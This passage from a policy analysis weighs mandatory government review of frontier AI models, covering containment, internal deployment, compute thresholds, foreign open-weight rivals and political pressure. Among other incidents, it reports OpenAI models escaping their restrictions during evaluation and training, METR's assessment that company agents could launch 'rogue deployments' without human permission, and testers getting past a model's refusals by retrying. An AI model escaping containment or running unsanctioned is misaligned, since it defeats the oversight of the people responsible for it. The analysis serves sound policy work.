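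Longer access helps too, but what testers can see matters as much as how long they have. AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards took weeks and depended on access to unreleased prototypes and models that did not refuse requests. Jurkovic and colleagues could have studied Anthropic's risk report for months without learning what they might have found in a few days with access to the company's monitoring system. A law could reduce the delay by letting testers start testing prototypes during development, as AISI did.

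Testers also need independence from whoever sets the standard. Under the June executive order, the NSA director both sets the classified standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessments while officials keep the final decision. It concedes that this would take more time and money.

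The incidents of 2026 also strengthen the case for security duties like SB 1047's, which depend little on predicting what a model will do. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's September escape and AISI's own test, a model had access to the live internet that it should not have had, or that nobody had considered carefully enough. Tighter containment would have stopped all three, even if nobody had predicted what the model would try. AISI now says that test environments must stop models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

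Containment does not stop customers from misusing a model after release, so it cannot replace testing the safeguards by attacking them. If a legislature added only one check before release, several weeks of such attacks by skilled outsiders would be a better choice than a maximum score on tests of dangerous abilities. Testers who break a filter give the engineers something specific to repair. A maximum score that nobody can justify would instead lead to disputes with the regulator when a model scores just above it.

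## How might developers, rivals and governments respond to a mandatory review?

The estimates of delay and benefit so far mostly assume that no one will change their behavior in response to a mandatory review, which is unlikely. A developer waiting for a decision can keep using its model internally, or design the next one so that the law doesn't cover it. Foreign rivals can use the delay to catch up, and officials can use their power over releases for political ends.

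### Longer use inside the company

METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that a powerful AI model can hurt the public before it goes on sale. Thieves could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals nobody gave it and sabotage the company's research. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because the customer bears most of the risk. METR instead compared AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which have to meet security rules long before they have anything to sell. METR still considered testing before release necessary, but wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

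Much of what has happened since supports METR. OpenAI's models escaped their restrictions in July and September 2026 during the company's own evaluation and training. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's statements that its staff widely used Mythos Preview in the later stages of the model's development and that it made them four times as productive on average. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet have made one that was hard to stop, but METR expected that to change within months.

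A review would not create this danger, since staff also use a model after its release. But it would extend the period when only insiders know what the model can do, and delay testing by outsiders, who have found serious faults in several models soon after launch. During the delay, the developer could also do research on chips it had set aside for customers. If a company already uses a model for 60 days before releasing it, a 30-day delay would lengthen its head start over the public by half.

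Competition currently limits how long companies wait to release their models. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* notes that OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months, whereas companies now tend to release models soon after they finish testing them. If every American developer had to wait for the same office's review, none would lose much ground to the others by waiting, and the pressure to release quickly would weaken. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a company selling a model that can do its engineers' work is also selling it to competitors, which is a reason to hold the model back even longer.

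The law could start the review before internal use, as the SAFE AI draft would, but this option is the most likely to slow research. To reduce the delay, the law could instead let staff use a new model while outside testers work on the same version, provided the developer has contained the model and is monitoring it.

Either rule needs a clear starting point. The California and New York laws refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither defines the word. They add that a model can gradually go from an experiment to an everyday tool without a clear launch. A legislature could set the starting point as, for example, the day more than 100 employees have access, or the first time an agent gets permission to change training code.

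Officials would also have to find out what companies were doing. New York's register will identify the developers to watch but not the models they use internally. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores for internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Developers would also report how long agents work without human direction and what share of internal computing goes to internal models. If that share jumped during a review, officials would know that the company was using the wait to speed up its research.

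Someone would have to check these reports. METR's pilot is a good start, but any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. A legal right of access would make an assessor less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

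### Staying outside the law

Most American bills decide which models to cover by counting training operations. Epoch AI (2026) has estimated the count for some well-known models:

| Model | Training operations | Score on Epoch's index | Over 10^26? | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No | No |
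| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No |

The usual American computing threshold would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 scored slightly higher. Epoch calls its computing estimates for the two models speculative, but GPT-5's true figure would have to be about 50 per cent above the estimate to cross the threshold. No state frontier law was in force when OpenAI released GPT-5, so the company presumably chose that amount of computing for commercial reasons. A company that wanted to avoid a review could deliberately stay below the threshold.

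Training after the main run makes it easier to build a more capable model while staying below a compute threshold. The American definitions count post-training operations, but reinforcement learning can sometimes add more ability per operation than a longer main run would. A developer could therefore shorten the main run and use the remaining operations for reinforcement learning.

The definitions don't count computing at the time of use, which Charnock and colleagues say can raise a model's effective ability far beyond what its training compute suggests. The gain looks modest on general benchmarks. OpenAI's recent "Pro" versions, which spend more computing on each answer, score between 0.5 and 1.6 points higher on Epoch's index than the ordinary versions, equivalent to about two to six weeks of progress. The gain may be larger for hacking, because an attack has many steps and a model with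 a bigger budget can keep trying. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes simulated attacks in which a model can use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Testers with a much smaller budget could miss an attack that an ordinary criminal could afford.

A developer can also change a model a little at a time. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February, judging each change too small to report. By March it may be a very different system. Suppose a law required a new review whenever an update raised a model's score by more than 2 points. Eight updates of 1 point each would add 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, without triggering a review. If the law instead compared each update with the last version that officials had reviewed,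 the third update would trigger one.

The EU's Code of Practice lists new tools and more computing at the time of use as reasons to update a model report, but the developer decides whether the change is material. American bills could copy the list and let the regulator make that decision. They could also cover any model that exceeds either the computing threshold or a set score on a test of ability, and let the agency lower the computing threshold, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow. Some developers might then try to score just below the limit on the ability test. Duties before training would still have to depend on computing. Reviewing each company on a fixed schedule, as METR has begun to do, would prevent a company from avoiding review by calling a new model an update.

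### Chinese and open-weight rivals

American law can stop a foreign company from selling access to Americans, but it has little power over model weights that anyone can download from abroad. How much a delay matters therefore depends on how far foreign models lag behind American ones, and estimates of that gap vary a lot.

In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, estimated the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the next day Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

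The headline was exaggerated. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in general ability as the time between a closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open-weight model with the same score. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November. By 3 December that lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out.

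The table shows how much of the lead would remain if a review delayed every American release while rivals kept to their own schedules.

| Lead of the best released closed or American models | Without a review | With a 30-day delay | With a 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release (Raschka) | 64 days | 34 days | None |
| Over open-weight models since January 2026, on average (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
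| Over open-weight models in hacking, mid-2026 (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 4 months |
| Over Chinese models since 2023, on average (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |

Closed models would keep their lead on every measure after a 30-day delay, but a 90-day delay would have let Kimi K3.1 Pro lead the closed models on the market for about 26 days.

People who oppose any delay are often thinking about customers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said the contest was over who "provides the digital lifeblood of the global economy", according to The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*. That contest was close in the summer of 2026. On one ranking, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces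 AI gap with U.S*. The government had delayed both of the American models that ranked higher, and neither had been generally available for much more than two weeks when Kimi K3 arrived. If officials had held them for another three weeks, the best model available to the public would have been Chinese for about six days. Kimi K3 was also priced 40 per cent below Opus 4.8.

But being in second place for six days would hardly have mattered. Few companies rebuild their software around a new model within a week, and a delay before release would not necessarily set back the developer's next training run. American laboratories would keep much the same lead in what they can build, and the government would already have access to the delayed model.

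Delaying a release might also slow rivals down. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, which means training a model on another model's answers. A company cannot distil a model it has no access to. If a rival always took the same time to copy an American model after its release, a 30-day delay would set both back 30 days and leave the gap unchanged. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much it relies on copying, so a 30-day delay could shorten the American lead by anywhere from zero to 30 days.

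Foreign models also limit what a review can achieve. If open-weight models keep matching American models' hacking ability four to seven months later, even a permanent ban on an American model would protect the public for only about that long. Safeguards on the open models are unlikely to help much, since UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again.

UK AISI regards the gap as preparation time for defenders to repair their systems using the best closed models. A review that kept a model from defenders for 30 days would waste a quarter of a four-month gap. A law could avoid this by giving defenders access on the first day of the review. Under the June executive order, they may have to wait up to 30 days after the government gets the model.

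American developers that publish weights have the best reason to complain. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months further behind than Kimi. Delaying Ergo for months of tests would do little good if attackers could already get the same help from Kimi's weights. Reviewers could quickly clear a model that was no more capable than weights already in circulation, and reserve the long tests for models that were. They would have to compare biology and hacking separately, because a model can be strong overall but much weaker at one of these, as Kimi K3 was.

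### Favouritism and political pressure

An official who can delay a model can use that power to reward friends and punish enemies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the Trump administration already has this power in practice, because the export controls on Anthropic's models were an implicit threat to every other developer. It quotes a post in which Sam Altman said OpenAI had been planning an open launch of GPT-5.6 until the government asked for a limited one.

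The think tank warns that without public rules, the White House could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude its Democratic counterpart. The White House could also hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, perhaps a company in which the president's family had invested. It could also secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release.

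These examples are hypothetical, and the think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, which gives some grounds for suspicion. But the harsher treatment of Anthropic is not enough to show bias, because Fable 5 was already on sale when the government acted and GPT-5.6 was not.

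The administration says the scheme is voluntary, and the White House order states a policy of getting "the best and most secure technology" into use rapidly. Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and foreign governments could learn what worried American agencies. These risks justify hiding the test questions, but not who gets early access or how long each company had to wait.

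The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. An electricity company might qualify because it runs part of the grid, while a party committee would have no obvious basis for qualifying. Public criteria would also help organisations that officials do not already know. The order directs the federal cybersecurity agency to make access easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but without published criteria they cannot tell whether they qualify for early access.

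A mandatory review would turn informal pressure into a legal power, so it would need stronger protections. The best protection against delay by officials is a deadline, provided the developer may release the model if they miss it. If silence counted as refusal, an official could block a model indefinitely without giving a reason. However, an understaffed office would let some models through untested under this rule, so the government would still need an emergency power for the worst cases.

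Courts are less useful against short delays, because a 30-day wait would usually be over before a judge ruled. They are better suited to outright refusals and to conditions about political content. Judges can review these well only if officials have to give written reasons based on published criteria. The written findings in the FRONTIER Act would help. PolicyRisk notes that courts would have to move quickly on cases about emergency orders. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override to apply no matter which legal authority the government uses, including export controls.

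### Do fixed costs favour the largest companies?

Critics also argue that compliance costs a small company about as much as a large one, and so protects the large one from competition. The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million per model partly supports this argument. That is about 0.03 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $5 billion in sales, but about 3 per cent for one with $50 million.

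However, the revenue and spending thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exempt most small companies from the expensive duties. A company counts as large under the FRONTIER Act if it spends at least $1 billion over three years, and €1.4 million is less than half a per cent of such a company's development budget for a year. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts spending on security and evaluation towards the threshold, so a careful company would reach it slightly sooner than a careless one. Congress could fix this by excluding both.

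The criticism is more persuasive against the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which applies to anyone who trains a large enough model. A queue would hurt a start-up with one product more than a company with ten. OpenAI kept engineers in Washington to answer officials' questions during the tests of GPT-5.6, which a start-up might struggle to do. The review office could reserve some staff for newcomers and charge fees in proportion to revenue.

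Exempting small companies reduces safety, though. With the chips and rental price from the earlier example, the computing that Epoch attributes to Kimi K2.5 would cost about $6.5 million, yet the model scored about as well as Grok 4. A well-funded start-up could afford that without coming near the revenue or spending thresholds. Company size is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a model should be tested for dangerous abilities, though it is a sensible way to decide how many reports and audits a company owes.
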